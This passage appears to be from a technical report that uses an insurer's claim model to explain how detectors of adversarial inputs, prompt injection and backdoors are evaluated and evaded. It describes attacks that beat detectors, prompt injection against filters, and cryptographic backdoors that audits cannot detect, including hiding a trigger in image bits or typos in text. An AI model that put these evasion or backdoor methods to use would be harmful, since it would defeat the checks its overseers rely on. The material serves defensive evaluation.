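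False alarms also accumulate as tests are repeated. An insurer that tests one model daily at the 5% level should expect about 18 a year. Hourly tests of 189 endpoints make 4,536 tests a day, and at the same level about 227 of them would raise an alarm even if no model had changed. Chauvin and colleagues therefore reported a change only when the statistic rose at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average and exceeded a fixed minimum.

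Averaging many scores reduces false alarms but can hide a few damning cases, as it did in the sabotage audit, so the insurer also needs to look at the highest scores. These need a baseline too, because the highest score tends to rise with the number of cases. If one harmless transcript in 1,000 gets the maximum score, a batch of 2,100 harmless transcripts has an 88% chance of containing at least one. A fair baseline is the top scores from an equally large batch produced by a trusted model.

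### What the errors cost

The best threshold depends on the cost of each kind of error. We assume that a missed attack costs the insurer $20,000 and a false alarm costs $10, half for an assessor's time and half for the business lost by delaying an honest customer. The table applies these costs to detector B on a day with 10 attacks, assuming assessors recognise every attack they review.

| False alarm rate | Attacks caught | Cost of missed attacks | Cost of false alarms | Total |
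|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8.3 | $34,000 | $100,000 | $134,000 |
| 0.1% | 5.8 | $84,000 | $10,000 | $94,000 |
| 0.01% | 3.3 | $133,000 | $1,000 | $134,000 |
| 0.001% | 1.6 | $167,000 | $100 | $167,000 |
| No detector | 0 | $200,000 | $0 | $200,000 |

A false alarm rate of 0.1% is the cheapest of these options, even though fewer than 1% of the alarms would be real. At these costs, catching one more attack is worth up to 2,000 more false alarms, so requiring half of the alarms to be real would be too strict. If a missed attack cost only $1,000, a rate of 0.01% would be cheapest, and at a rate of 1% the detector would cost about ten times as much as the fraud.

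The number of assessors may set a tighter limit than the money. At ten minutes each, 1,000 alarms a day would occupy 21 people. If the insurer can spare only five, they can review 240 alarms a day, and the false alarm rate cannot exceed about 0.024%. Assessors who rarely see a real attack may start to dismiss alarms too quickly. The insurer can measure this by adding known attacks to their queue and counting how many they recognise.

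The cost of a false alarm also depends on how the insurer responds. Another automatic check costs a fraction of a cent, while wrongly refusing a claim may lose a customer or lead to a lawsuit. The insurer can therefore set a low threshold for running a second check and a much higher one for refusing to pay.

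## Testing a detector against an attacker who knows it

The costs above depend on attacks scoring as they did when the insurer tested the detector, but an adaptive attacker will change the attack. Suppose the insurer's staff paste white squares into 200 photographs and the detector flags them all. It may have learned to recognise tampering in general or only white squares, and the test doesn't show which. If it recognises only white squares, a fraudster could get past it with a grey dot.

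An attacker can also evade a detector systematically. The search for an adversarial photograph already balances a small change against getting the right answer. To get past a detector as well, the attacker adds a penalty and looks for the photograph *x′* that minimises

size of the change + *c* · [ distance from the answer "pay" + max(0, *s*(*x′*) − *τ*) ]

where *s* is the detector's suspicion score, *τ* is its alarm threshold and *c* sets the balance. The penalty disappears once the photograph scores below the threshold.

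### Ten detectors in 2017

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017), Carlini and Wagner tested ten detectors from seven papers this way. They first used a strong attack that ignored the detector, then designed attacks using full knowledge of it. The tests used images of handwritten digits and small photographs from CIFAR-10.

| What the detector relied on | Attacker unaware of it | Attacker who knew it |
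|---|---|---|
| Examples of adversarial images, used to train a classifier (two detectors) | Caught at least 98% on digits; on photographs, catching 70% meant 40% false alarms | Always succeeded on digits, with changes about 10% larger |
| Unusual activity in the model's inner layers | Caught 81%, with 28% false alarms | Succeeded with changes 34% larger but still invisible |
| Patterns that are rare in ordinary images | Worked on digits, not on photographs | Succeeded by avoiding those patterns |
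| Removing those patterns before classification | Not reported | Model easier to fool than an ordinary unprotected one |
| Rare patterns in the inner layers | Caught 62% on digits, with 37% false alarms | Already beaten |
| A statistical comparison of two sets of images | Found no difference | Already beaten |
| Distance from training images in the last inner layer | Worked on digits, not on photographs | Succeeded on digits with changes 86% larger, which were becoming visible |
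| Unstable answers when parts of the model are randomly switched off | Caught 75% on digits and 95% on photographs | Succeeded 98% of the time; changes to photographs were five times as large but still invisible |
| Blurring the image | Corrected 80% of digits that had only just fooled the model | Succeeded with changes no larger than before |

None of the ten detectors withstood an attacker who knew about it, and six were much weaker than their designers believed even against an attacker who did not. The designers had often tested with weak attacks. For example, the detector that monitored inner layers caught 99% of simple attacks, but its performance fell to the figures in the table against the stronger attack.

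Several detectors relied on a feature of the test data that seemed to be a property of adversarial images. The digits sit in the middle of a black frame, and the attack left faint traces on the border, creating patterns that ordinary digits almost never had. The photographs have no black border, so this difference disappeared. The detector based on distance from training images did even worse on photographs, where it rated 80% of the adversarial versions as more normal than the originals.

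Carlini and Wagner considered every detector completely broken except the one that randomly switched off parts of the model. That detector still caught 60% of the images from their first attack designed for it. They then changed the quantity that the search minimised, and the attack succeeded 98% of the time. If they had stopped after the first attempt, they would have reported that the detector mostly worked.

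Most of these attacks used the model's and the detector's weights, which a claimant would not have. But Carlini and Wagner also trained two copies of one protected digit classifier on separate halves of the data and attacked one using only the weights of the other. The attack worked 98% of the time. Keeping a detector's weights secret may therefore give little protection if an attacker can build a similar one.

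### What a detection claim implies

Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that recognising a tampered photograph is closer in difficulty to classifying it correctly than it seems, even though the detector need not work out what the original showed.

A classifier is robust on an image *x* at radius *ε* if it gives the correct label to *x* and to every image within a distance *ε* of it. The detector in the proof either labels an image or rejects it. It is robust at radius *ε* if it labels *x* correctly and either rejects or correctly labels every other image within *ε*. Anyone who has such a detector can build a classifier that is robust at half the radius:

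1. Run the detector on the incoming image *x̂*. If it gives a label, return that label.
2. If it rejects *x̂*, search all images within *ε*/2 of *x̂* for one that it accepts. Call this image *x′*.
3. Return the detector's label for *x′*.

Suppose the attacker has moved the original image *x* by at most *ε*/2. The search in step 2 must find something, because *x* itself lies within *ε*/2 of *x̂* and the detector accepts it. The search may find a different image first, but that image can't be far from the original:

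*d*(*x*, *x′*) ≤ *d*(*x*, *x̂*) + *d*(*x̂*, *x′*) ≤ *ε*/2 + *ε*/2 = *ε*

The detector either rejects or correctly labels every image within *ε* of the original. It accepted *x′*, so its label for *x′* is correct.

A radius of 8/255 lets each brightness value, on a scale from 0 to 255, change by up to 8. If a value is 100 in the original, the detector handles values from 92 to 108. An attacker limited to 4/255 can raise the value to 104. The search then covers 100 to 108, which is still within the detector's range.

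A detector that is robust on 90% of CIFAR-10 images at 8/255 therefore yields a classifier that is robust on at least 90% at 4/255. That would have been a record when Tramèr wrote, since the best classifier trained without extra data was robust on about 79%.

Nobody could run this classifier in practice. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, and with nine options for each, step 2 may have to search 9^3,072 images, or about 10^2,931. But the construction needs no extra training data, and Tramèr argues that a lack of data limits robust classifiers more than a lack of computing power does, though he acknowledges that this is not settled. If unlimited computing alone could make classifiers robust, an extraordinary detection claim would be less suspicious.

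A buyer can use the result to check a published claim. The robust accuracy that the claim implies is at least 100% minus the sum of the false alarm rate, the share of missed attacks and the model's ordinary error rate. For one detector, these rates were 20%, 19% and 5% for changes with a total length of up to 4, which implies a robust accuracy of at least 56%. The best classifier Tramèr knew of reached 10% at a length of 2. He found that the claims for 12 of 14 published detectors implied classifiers far better than any known. Other researchers had already broken several of the 14.

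The check assumes that detection rates measured on particular attacks hold for every attack of the same size. A vendor who claims only to detect a list of known attacks isn't claiming a breakthrough, but also gives no assurance about other attacks.

The theorem covers detectors that judge each input separately. A stateful detector may accept a photograph that arrives alone and flag the same photograph after forty similar ones, so the search cannot rely on a fixed answer for each input. The proof also requires a distance that obeys the inequality above. Tramèr notes that the usual measure of a pasted patch, the number of adjoining pixels it covers, does not obey it. The theorem also does not show that backdoor detection is hard, because a detector that is meant only to recognise triggers is not guaranteed to handle every small change to an image.

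### Language-model defences since 2025

The recommendation model also faces the threat of prompt injection, in which text that a model reads contains instructions its operator never intended. For instance, a claimant could write an instruction to recommend payment into their statement. Developers sell filters meant to recognise such text.

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most of the papers that introduced these defences had reported attack success rates near zero. When the researchers adapted their attacks to each defence, the success rate exceeded 90% for most of the defences. Four of the defences were filters, and the attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against three of them and 71% of the time against the fourth. The tests differed between defences, so these figures can't be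 used to rank them.

The researchers also ran a competition with more than 500 participants. On a selected set of scenarios, an automated attack succeeded in 69%, while the participants together succeeded in all of them. A supplier's report that an automated attack found nothing is therefore weak evidence of safety. Many of the successful texts did not look harmful, so a filter strict enough to catch them would also have flagged many honest ones.

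The automated attacks on the filters ran under favourable conditions, including ample computing power and access to the filter's score after each attempt. Nasr and colleagues wanted to know whether the defences could be beaten, not how much effort that would take. A claimant who sees only the insurer's final decision would have a harder task, though some of the human attackers succeeded with limited feedback.

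Adding more filters helps less than multiplying their miss rates suggests. *Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017) had already found that combinations of weak image defences were not much stronger than their parts. If two filters miss shares *p*₁ and *p*₂ of the attacks, and *ρ* is the correlation between their misses, the share that gets past both is

*p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ* · √[ *p*₁(1 − *p*₁) · *p*₂(1 − *p*₂) ]

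Two filters that each miss 20% would together miss 4% if their misses were independent, but 12% if the correlation were 0.5.

In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) measured this problem with seven safeguards on two older open-weight models. In every comparison precise enough to judge, more attacks got past the whole stack than predicted from separate tests of its parts. The stack also refused 83% of harmless test prompts, compared with the predicted 60%. A buyer should therefore ask for tests of the complete system.

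In early tests, defences that restrict what a model can do have held up better than those that try to recognise malicious text. In *Composable Trust for Language Models* (2026), adaptive attackers sometimes changed the task or format of an answer, but all 12 of their attempts to authorise an action failed. Twelve failures alone are compatible with a true success rate of up to 22%, although the paper also offers a formal guarantee. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) tests another such defence and reports that attacks succeeded 4.2% of the time before the attacker adapted and 2.6% after, but describes these results as preliminary. The insurer could apply the same idea by having a separate program limit how much can be paid without human approval, whatever the model recommends.

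### How to evaluate a detector

The insurer can ask a vendor for evidence of each step below, or carry out the steps itself.

| Step | Error it guards against | How the error shows in a paper |
|---|---|---|
| Write down the attacker's goals, knowledge and abilities | A claim too vague to refute | The paper promises robustness without limits, or assumes that the attacker has never heard of the detector |
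| Test kinds of attack that the designer did not use | A detector that recognises only familiar attacks | The same attacks appear in training and testing |
| Hold out whole datasets and model families | A detector that recognises where an example came from | The authors split pooled data at random, or test only one model |
| Report detection at a fixed low false alarm rate | A good average that hides poor performance at a usable threshold | The paper gives only accuracy or ROC-AUC, or picks a new threshold for each dataset |
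| Have someone other than the designer attack it | A weak attack that makes the detector look strong | The designers ran the only adaptive attack, or reused one made for an older defence |
| Repeat the tests after updates | A result for a system that no longer exists | The paper gives no version, or the designers changed the detector after the last attack |

For the first step, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, recommend assuming that the attacker knows how the defence works. The operator may keep a small secret if it is easy to replace and queries cannot reveal it. The secret value in Blacklight's hashes is meant to be such a secret. The insurer might specify a claimant who has read the vendor's documentation, can file 20 claims a year, sees only the final decision and wants it to be "pay". It should also specify how far the claimant may alter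 a photograph. Carlini and Wagner's 2017 study included attackers unaware of the detector only to show that some detectors failed even against them. In the 2019 guide, Carlini and colleagues regret that the study did not make this clear and discourage others from citing it to justify testing against such attackers.

Testing unfamiliar attacks matters because a detector's strength can depend on the kind of attack. Alotaibi and Ahmed found that a classifier of harmful prompts and answers cut the success rate of one attack from 74% to 3%, but a different kind of attack, with a thirtieth of the search budget, succeeded 19% of the time. Averaging over attacks can also understate the risk. If one attack gets past a detector on 50 of 100 photographs and another does so on the other 50, the average success rate is 50%, but someone who tries both gets all 100 through. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a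 False Sense of Security* (2018) therefore suggests scoring each input by the best attack on it.

Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, shows that testing without held-out datasets can overstate a detector's performance. He trained detectors of malicious prompts on 18 datasets, many of which were entirely malicious or entirely harmless, so a detector could score well by recognising the dataset. With a random split, the ROC-AUC was 0.996. When he trained on all but one dataset and tested on the one left out, it fell to 0.912. The model family mattered too, since on one set of attacks the detector built on a Llama model caught 98.9% and the one built on a small Qwen model caught none. These detectors use the models' internal activity, but one that uses only text could learn the same shortcuts. Fomin stresses that his test does not cover attackers who adapt.

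The false alarm rate needs the same care. One commercial detector in Fomin's comparison caught 99.8% of attacks but flagged 82.4% of harmless prompts. A detector with a high ROC-AUC may still fail under attack. One of Alotaibi and Ahmed's detectors scored 0.93 on ordinary harmful and harmless prompts, but blocked none of the adapted attacks at its chosen threshold. The threshold should also stay fixed when the data change. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) describes an evaluation that sets one threshold at a low false alarm rate and checks it on datasets left out of training.

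Designers often test their own defences too gently, even when they try to be thorough. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) examined thirteen defences from leading conferences. Almost all of the designers had run adaptive attacks, but the researchers got around every defence with simpler attacks than the designers had used. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) likewise found that a newer defence had very little robustness.

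A reader can sometimes spot a weak attack in the published results. Its success rate should rise as the attacker is allowed to change more of the image, and should eventually reach 100%, because an attacker with no limit can replace the whole photograph. If the rate levels off before then, the attack is probably faulty. Carlini and colleagues warn that a defence can pass every item on their checklist and still be useless. An outside team that fails to beat a detector has not proved it secure, so the insurer should ask how long the team tried and what it knew.

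After the detector is updated, the old attacks may fail only because they were designed for the old version. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* requires the attacker to know the new defence and design new attacks against it. The insurer should also repeat the tests when the supplier changes the underlying model, even if the detector stays the same.

### What a beatable detector is worth

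Carlini and colleagues see very little value in tests against attackers who do not adapt. Nasr and colleagues consider such tests misleading but still recommend detectors as a limited part of a defence, because they are easy to install and stop some unsophisticated attacks. These positions are compatible because a detector can be useful against careless attackers even if stopping them does not show that it is secure.

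A detector can also make a successful attack more expensive, as Chen and colleagues' detector did even when the attacker disguised the queries.

Suppose nine of the insurer's ten daily attacks use familiar methods and the tenth comes from an expert who can always evade the detector. If the detector catches 90% of the familiar attacks, it stops an average of 8.1 attacks a day. At $20,000 per attack, that saves $162,000, while false alarms at a rate of 0.1% cost $10,000. Even if only one attack a day used a familiar method, the detector would save $18,000, which is still more than the false alarms cost.

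This benefit lasts only while the expert's method stays rare. If the expert sells it and half the attackers adopt it, the daily saving falls to $90,000. If all ten adopt it, the detector saves nothing and the insurer still pays for the false alarms. In the alarm log, this would look like a drop in attacks, so the insurer should also have assessors check a random sample of the claims that the detector passes.

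## What no test of behaviour can establish

A tester who finds no trigger may have missed one that a better method would find. But for one kind of backdoor, Goldwasser and colleagues proved that no practical method, including any not yet invented, can find a trigger through queries alone. The proof rests on an assumption that most modern cryptography also needs.

### What "undetectable" means

The paper defines a backdoor as a pair of algorithms:

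- Backdoor trains a model and returns it together with a secret key.
- Activate takes an input and the key, and returns a slightly altered input to which the model gives the attacker's answer.

A dishonest supplier would run Backdoor once, before delivering the model, and Activate once for every fraudulent claim.

Now imagine an auditor who receives a model and doesn't know whether it came from Backdoor or from honest training. The auditor may choose each query in light of the earlier answers and analyse the results in any way that takes a practical amount of computing. The backdoor is undetectable by query if, for every such procedure *A*,

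| P(*A* raises an alarm on the backdoored model) − P(*A* raises an alarm on the honest model) | ≤ *δ*(*n*)

where *n* sets the length of the key and *δ*(*n*) shrinks faster than 1/*n*, 1/*n*² or any other fixed power of 1/*n*. In other words, the detection rate practically equals the false alarm rate, so no detector of this kind can have a ROC-AUC noticeably above 0.5.

### A trigger made from a digital signature

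Phones use digital signatures to check that an update comes from the manufacturer. The manufacturer computes a signature for each update with a secret signing key. Every phone has the matching verification key, which is public and can only check signatures. If anyone alters the update, the check fails. A secure scheme must also prevent someone who has collected many signed messages, even messages of their own choosing, from signing a new one without the secret key.

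Such schemes exist if one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Most cryptographers believe that one-way functions exist, but nobody has proved it.

Changing one of the 150,528 brightness values in a photograph by a single level is invisible, so the last binary digit of each value is a good hiding place. The supplier could reserve 513 of these digits, one for the answer *y* that the fraudster wants and 512 for a signature *σ*. The rest of the photograph, *w*, together with *y*, is the message. If *h* is the honest model, the backdoored model is

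*h̃*(*w*, *y*, *σ*) = *y*, if *σ* is a valid signature of (*w*, *y*)

*h̃*(*w*, *y*, *σ*) = *h*(*w*, *y*, *σ*), otherwise

To use the backdoor, the fraudster takes the photograph of the scratched door, sets *y* to "pay", signs the message with the secret key and writes the signature into the reserved digits. In an ordinary photograph those digits are meaningless, so the check fails and the honest model answers. Goldwasser and colleagues show that a neural network can carry out the check, and that four layers are enough for some signature schemes.

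Suppose an auditor without the signing key finds an input on which the honest model *h* and the backdoored model *h̃* give different answers. The models differ only on inputs with a valid signature, so the auditor has forged one. Any practical method of finding such inputs would therefore be a practical method of forging signatures, which a secure scheme rules out. Until the auditor finds such an input, every answer from the backdoored model matches the honest model's, so no analysis of the answers can tell the two apart.

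Suppose, as an idealised case, that each photograph has exactly one valid 128-bit tag and the auditor can only guess it. There are 2¹²⁸ possible tags, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸, so a trillion guesses would include the right one with a probability of about 3 × 10⁻²⁷. Making that many guesses would take about 2,700 years at a million queries a day. Near misses would not help, because a tag with one wrong bit is as useless as a random one.

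The scanner BAIT would find nothing either, because it looks for planted text that leaks into answers without the trigger, and here none does. It is also impossible to certify by query that a model has no adversarial inputs. Even if an ideal training method produced a model with none, a supplier could add the signature check, and every input would then have an adversarial version that only the key holder could find.

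Fine-tuning may not remove the backdoor. On ordinary inputs the signature check always fails, and in most natural designs a small change to the check's weights doesn't alter the model's answer. The gradient for those weights is therefore zero, so training doesn't change them. Goldwasser and colleagues also describe protecting a whole network by running three copies and returning the majority answer. Changing a single weight affects at most one copy and cannot change the majority, so every gradient is zero. A buyer would probably notice that fine-tuning this network had no effect, which makes the plain signature check the more worrying design.

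### Triggers that observers cannot copy

Unlike a backdoor triggered by a white square, the signature backdoor is non-replicable, so seeing triggered inputs doesn't help anyone make new ones. The formal definition compares an attacker who has only the model with one who can also request triggered versions of many chosen inputs. The second attacker must have practically no better chance than the first of producing a new adversarial input. The definition has to compare the two because the model may have natural flaws that either attacker could find.

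Each signature fits only one photograph, which protects the business of a fraudster who sells the service. A customer who pays for one claim can't reuse the signature on another or resell it.

The insurer is also limited in what it can do after catching a triggered claim. If the trigger were a white square, it could block white squares after the first case, but each new signature will look nothing like the last. Someone with the weights would be in a better position, because this backdoor isn't designed to be hidden from them. If they found the verification key in the network, they could use it to check every incoming claim for a valid signature.

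### A backdoor hidden in the random numbers

Weight access does not always help. Goldwasser and colleagues also built a backdoor that stays undetectable even if the auditor has the weights and the training data. It applies to random Fourier features, a simple method that trains only the last layer of a network. The model is

*h*(*x*) = sign( Σᵢ *wᵢ* · cos(2π(*gᵢ* · *x* + *bᵢ*)) )

Here *gᵢ* · *x* is the sum of the input values, each multiplied by its matching random number, and *bᵢ* is a random shift. Training determines only the weights *wᵢ*.

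The dishonest supplier picks a secret change *k* and draws the random numbers so that *gᵢ* · *k* is always very close to a whole number plus one half, such as 3.5 or −1.5. Adding *k* to an input then moves each cosine by an odd number of half turns, which reverses its sign:

cos(2π(*gᵢ* · (*x* + *k*) + *bᵢ*)) ≈ −cos(2π(*gᵢ* · *x* + *bᵢ*))

For example, if *gᵢ* · *x* + *bᵢ* is 0.1, the cosine is cos(2π × 0.1), or about 0.81. Adding 3.5 changes it to cos(2π × 3.6), or about −0.81. Every term changes sign in this way, so the sum does too, which reverses the model's answer.

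An auditor would have to detect that the numbers *gᵢ* follow a pattern along one unknown direction among a great many. This is a version of a problem called continuous learning with errors. An efficient method for solving it would also solve lattice problems, which concern grids of points in many dimensions and underlie encryption meant to resist quantum computers.

The supplier can run the agreed algorithm on the agreed data and tamper only with the random numbers. A proof that the training ran as specified would not reassure the buyer unless the buyer also supplied those numbers or helped to generate them. The weakness of this design is that anyone who has an input both with and without the trigger can subtract one from the other to get *k*, which works on almost every other input too.

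The construction is very different from the insurer's model. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) points out that the construction covers only single-layer networks whose weights come from a known random distribution, and that the 2022 work did not test it on any real architecture. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) describes a later implementation and reports that parts of the construction are harder to build than the theory suggests. Theoretical work has also moved towards larger networks. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) claims a backdoor that no algorithm can detect, however much computing power the auditor has.

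### Obfuscated networks and language models

A supplier may want to scramble a model before delivery to protect its trade secrets. Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues showed in *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) that scrambling can also hide a backdoor. They assume a tool called indistinguishability obfuscation, which rewrites a program without changing what it does. If two programs of the same size give the same output on every input, nobody can tell in practice which of them a rewritten version came from.

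In this scheme, an honest supplier trains a network, converts it into a circuit of logic gates, obfuscates the circuit and converts it back into a network. A dishonest supplier does the same but inserts a trigger before the obfuscation. The trigger requires a secret seed and a valid signature, and the signature makes it non-replicable.

The seed is what makes the proof work. The altered circuit contains a long string *r*, and the trigger fires only if the input includes a seed that a public generator expands into *r*. The generator turns 128 random bits into 256 bits that look random. The proof compares three circuits:

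1. The honest circuit has no trigger.
2. The dead circuit has a trigger whose string *r* is truly random. There are 2²⁵⁶ possible strings and only 2¹²⁸ seeds, so the chance that any seed fits is at most 2⁻¹²⁸. The trigger can almost certainly never fire, and the circuit behaves exactly like the honest one.
3. The live circuit has a string *r* that the supplier generated from a real seed.

Obfuscation makes the honest and dead circuits indistinguishable because they do the same thing. The generator makes the dead and live circuits indistinguishable because its output looks random. An auditor therefore can't tell the live circuit from the honest one, even with all the weights.

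For a language model, the supplier would build in two models, an honest one and a malicious one that takes over when the trigger appears. Text has no last digits that can be changed unnoticed, so the attacker has to hide the seed another way. Kalavasis and colleagues suggest typos, with a correct spelling standing for 0 and a common misspelling for 1. At one bit per word, a 128-bit seed would need 128 words, more than many claims contain. They assume that a suitable way of hiding the seed exists, and they leave open what non-replicability should mean for text.

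They describe their constructions as purely theoretical, and *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* says that such obfuscation is still impractical. The guarantee also applies only to comparisons between obfuscated networks, so a buyer who insisted on a network straight from ordinary training might well notice if it received one built from logic gates.

### How far the result reaches

The signature result doesn't need such an unusual tool, and Goldwasser and colleagues think it could be practical. If the insurer believed there was a 1% chance that its supplier had planted this backdoor, its estimate should still be 1% no matter how many test claims the model handles without fault.

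The attacker must be able to build the signature check into the model. A dishonest supplier could do this, and perhaps an employee with write access to the weights. A contractor who can only slip marked photographs into the training data would need the model to learn the signature check from examples during ordinary training, and none of these papers shows how to achieve that. The theorem therefore doesn't show that backdoors made by poisoning are undetectable. Goldwasser and colleagues expect such backdoors to fail their strictest standard, because statistical methods can find traces of poisoning inside the model. BAIT's results show that some kinds of poisoning leave traces in the model's answers too.

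The theorem also assumes that the auditor has no triggered input. That is normally true before deployment, but not once the fraudster files a claim. The insurer then has a photograph of a scratched door and the answer "pay", and an assessor who looks at both can see that something is wrong. If assessors review a random 1% of payments, they have a 95% chance of seeing at least one of 300 fraudulent ones.

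An insurer that suspects a claim could change the last digits of the photograph's brightness values at random and send it through the model again. A valid signature would not survive this, so the answer would go back to "refuse". The answer might also change back for a photograph with an ordinary adversarial change, so the test would suggest tampering without identifying the method. The fraudster also needs the insurer's system to pass on the photograph unaltered, because resizing or compressing it would probably destroy the signature.

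### Recognising a trigger when it arrives

Since the triggered input has to arrive at some point, a defender might try to recognise it then. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, studied when this is possible. They describe a game:

1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an honest model *f* that answers yes or no.
2. Chance picks the trigger *x*\* from that distribution.
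3. The attacker builds a backdoored model *f*\* that gives the wrong answer on *x*\* and differs from *f* on at most a share *ε* of inputs.
4. The defender receives either *f* with an ordinary input or *f*\* with the trigger, with equal probability, and has to say which.

The attacker must choose the honest model *f* before learning the trigger. Otherwise the attacker could choose an *f* that already treats the trigger as an exception, and a backdoored model whose only exception is a different input. Whether the defender received *f* with an ordinary input or the backdoored model with the trigger, they would see a model with one exception and an input that is not that exception, so they could only guess which case they were in.

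The answer depends on how flexible the model is. The Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension of a class of models is the largest number of inputs to which the class can give every possible combination of answers. A rule that pays every claim below some amount has a VC dimension of 1, because no choice of amount will pay a $900 claim and refuse a $500 one. Christiano and colleagues prove that a defender with unlimited computing power can win with a probability of at most

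max( 1/2, 1 − Θ(*d* · *ε*) )

where *d* is the VC dimension and Θ stands for "up to a constant factor". The defender does well if *ε* is much smaller than 1/*d*.

One way to detect a backdoor is to learn the model again from its own answers. The defender collects the model's answers to a batch of ordinary inputs, uses them to predict the answer to the suspicious input, and repeats this with fresh batches. If most of the predictions differ from the model's actual answer, the defender raises an alarm. The batches seldom contain an input that the backdoor affects, so the predictions show how the model would have answered without the backdoor.

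With a VC dimension of 1,000 and a backdoor that affects one input in a million, the proof uses batches of about 200,000 inputs. Each batch then has at most a one in five chance of including an affected input, and voting removes most of the resulting errors, so the defender fails at most about 1.5% of the time. A rarer trigger is harder to find by testing before deployment, but it helps the defender here because it allows larger batches and therefore better predictions.

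The defender in the game may inspect the model, but this method uses only the model's answers, so the insurer could try a rough version of it. The insurer would train several copies of a base model unrelated to the supplier's on the supplier's answers to ordinary claims. It would then refer a claim to an assessor when the supplier's model approves it but most of the insurer's models would refuse it.

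However, the guarantee would not carry over. The prediction method in the general proof takes exponential time. A faster version exists for classes of models that an efficient algorithm can learn to any desired accuracy from examples, but nobody has shown that large neural networks are such a class. A real fraudster also chooses which claim to file, and could pick one that the insurer's models are likely to get wrong as well.

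Christiano and colleagues prove that no efficient defender can do noticeably better than a coin flip for the class of all circuits of practical size. This holds even if the defender can read the whole circuit, provided that one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist.

Between these extremes, a defender who can read the model may find it easier to detect a backdoor than to learn the model. A decision tree sends each input through a series of yes-or-no questions to an answer at the end of a branch. Suppose a tree has at most 1,000 branches, all inputs are equally likely and the backdoor affects at most one input in 2⁴⁰, or about a trillion. A branch with 20 questions receives one input in 2²⁰, so fewer than 0.1% of inputs end up on branches that long or longer. In the honest tree, the trigger therefore almost always follows a branch with fewer than 20 questions. If its branch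 in the backdoored tree were also that short, the two trees would disagree on every input that follows both branches, which is more than one in 2⁴⁰. The trigger's branch in the backdoored tree must therefore have more than 20 questions. The defender can raise an alarm whenever an input reaches 20 questions, with false alarms and misses both below 0.1%.

Counting the questions requires seeing inside the tree. The paper calls defences of this kind mechanistic and expresses hope for more of them, but has few examples so far.

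### Removing the effect without finding the trigger

A defender can also try to make a trigger useless without knowing whether there is one. Goldwasser and colleagues propose adding random noise to many copies of an input and averaging the model's answers:

*h̄*(*x*) = E[ *h̃*(*x* + *t*) ]

Each value of the noise *t* follows a bell curve with standard deviation *σ*, which here means the size of the noise and no longer a signature. Let "refuse" count as −1 and "pay" as 1. However the supplier built the model, a change of length ‖*x* − *x*′‖ can then move the average by at most

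|*h̄*(*x*) − *h̄*(*x*′)| ≤ (*e*√2 / *σ*) · ‖*x* − *x*′‖

The factor *e*√2 is about 3.8. If *σ* is ten times the length of the change, the average moves by at most 0.38, too little to turn a clear "refuse" into "pay". The bound also applies to ordinary adversarial inputs, which most of the run-time screens would miss.

The guarantee calls for much more noise than is needed in practice. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, a 512-bit signature changes about 256 values by 1/255 each, which gives the whole change a length of about 0.06. To keep the signature's effect below 0.5 by this formula, *σ* would have to be about half the brightness range, which would ruin any photograph. But noise of one or two brightness levels would scramble the last digits and make the signature invalid.

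Noise also reduces accuracy, because it may hide a faint scratch. The paper bounds the added error at 2*Lσ*√*d*, where *d* is now the number of values in the input and *L* is the fastest rate at which the correct answer can change. For the insurer's photographs √*d* is 388, so with *σ* at 0.1 the bound is too loose to be useful. But the protection doesn't depend on this bound, so the insurer can safely add noise and measure the accuracy on claims it has already assessed.

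Averaging over noisy copies also takes many queries. By the standard formula, estimating the average to within 0.1 with 95% confidence requires about 740 copies per payment. Checking only the 20,000 large payments made each day would then take nearly 15 million queries a day, which would cost about $35,000 at Clarifai's old price. Clear cases would need fewer copies.

An attacker who knows the noise level can use a larger trigger. A white square of 20 by 20 pixels can change a photograph by a length of about 35, and noise with *σ* = 0.1 hardly affects it. Goldwasser and colleagues note that an attacker can also make a signature survive noise by spreading it over more of the input with an error-correcting code, which lets the model recover the signature when some digits are wrong. The defender can add more noise, but at some point the model stops being useful. The paper's answer is that people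 or other tools should be able to notice such large changes. That is plausible for a white square on a photograph, but less so when the trigger is the length of a text.

Researchers have since looked for remedies that do not depend on the trigger's size. Christiano and colleagues describe a 2024 result by Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, in which the defender queries a suspect model and computes a label that is accurate on average, without deciding whether the model has a backdoor. The efficient versions cover functions that are nearly linear or polynomial, and a model that judges photographs of damaged cars is unlikely to be that simple.

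## What access to weights and training data adds, and what to do without it

Suppose the supplier lets an outside auditor examine the model's weights and training data. The insurer wants to know how much more the auditor could find than its own staff can by sending it claims. TrojAI, a programme that the US intelligence research agency IARPA started in 2020, spent several years on this problem. Its teams worked on finished models because buyers often know little or nothing about how the supplier trained a model.

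### Weight analysis and trigger inversion

Weight analysis looks for statistical anomalies in the parameters without running the model. In the simplified digit model described earlier, the trigger works only if the corner pixel's weight is large, so an auditor might find it by sorting the weights by size. Reese and colleagues report that such methods are fast, need little computation, and work best on small models when the auditor has a reference set of other models. On large, complex networks, the traces of a backdoor become statistically insignificant.

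As a rough calculation, suppose ordinary weights follow a bell curve and a backdoor leaves one weight five standard deviations above the average. A clean model with 10,000 weights has about a 0.3% chance of containing such a weight by accident, so finding one would give an auditor good reason for suspicion. A clean model with 10 billion weights would contain almost 2,900 of them, so finding one would not suggest a backdoor.

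Trigger inversion, the approach behind Neural Cleanse, looks for a pattern that forces a chosen label by minimising

average error of the answer "pay" on the marked photographs + *c* · size of the pattern

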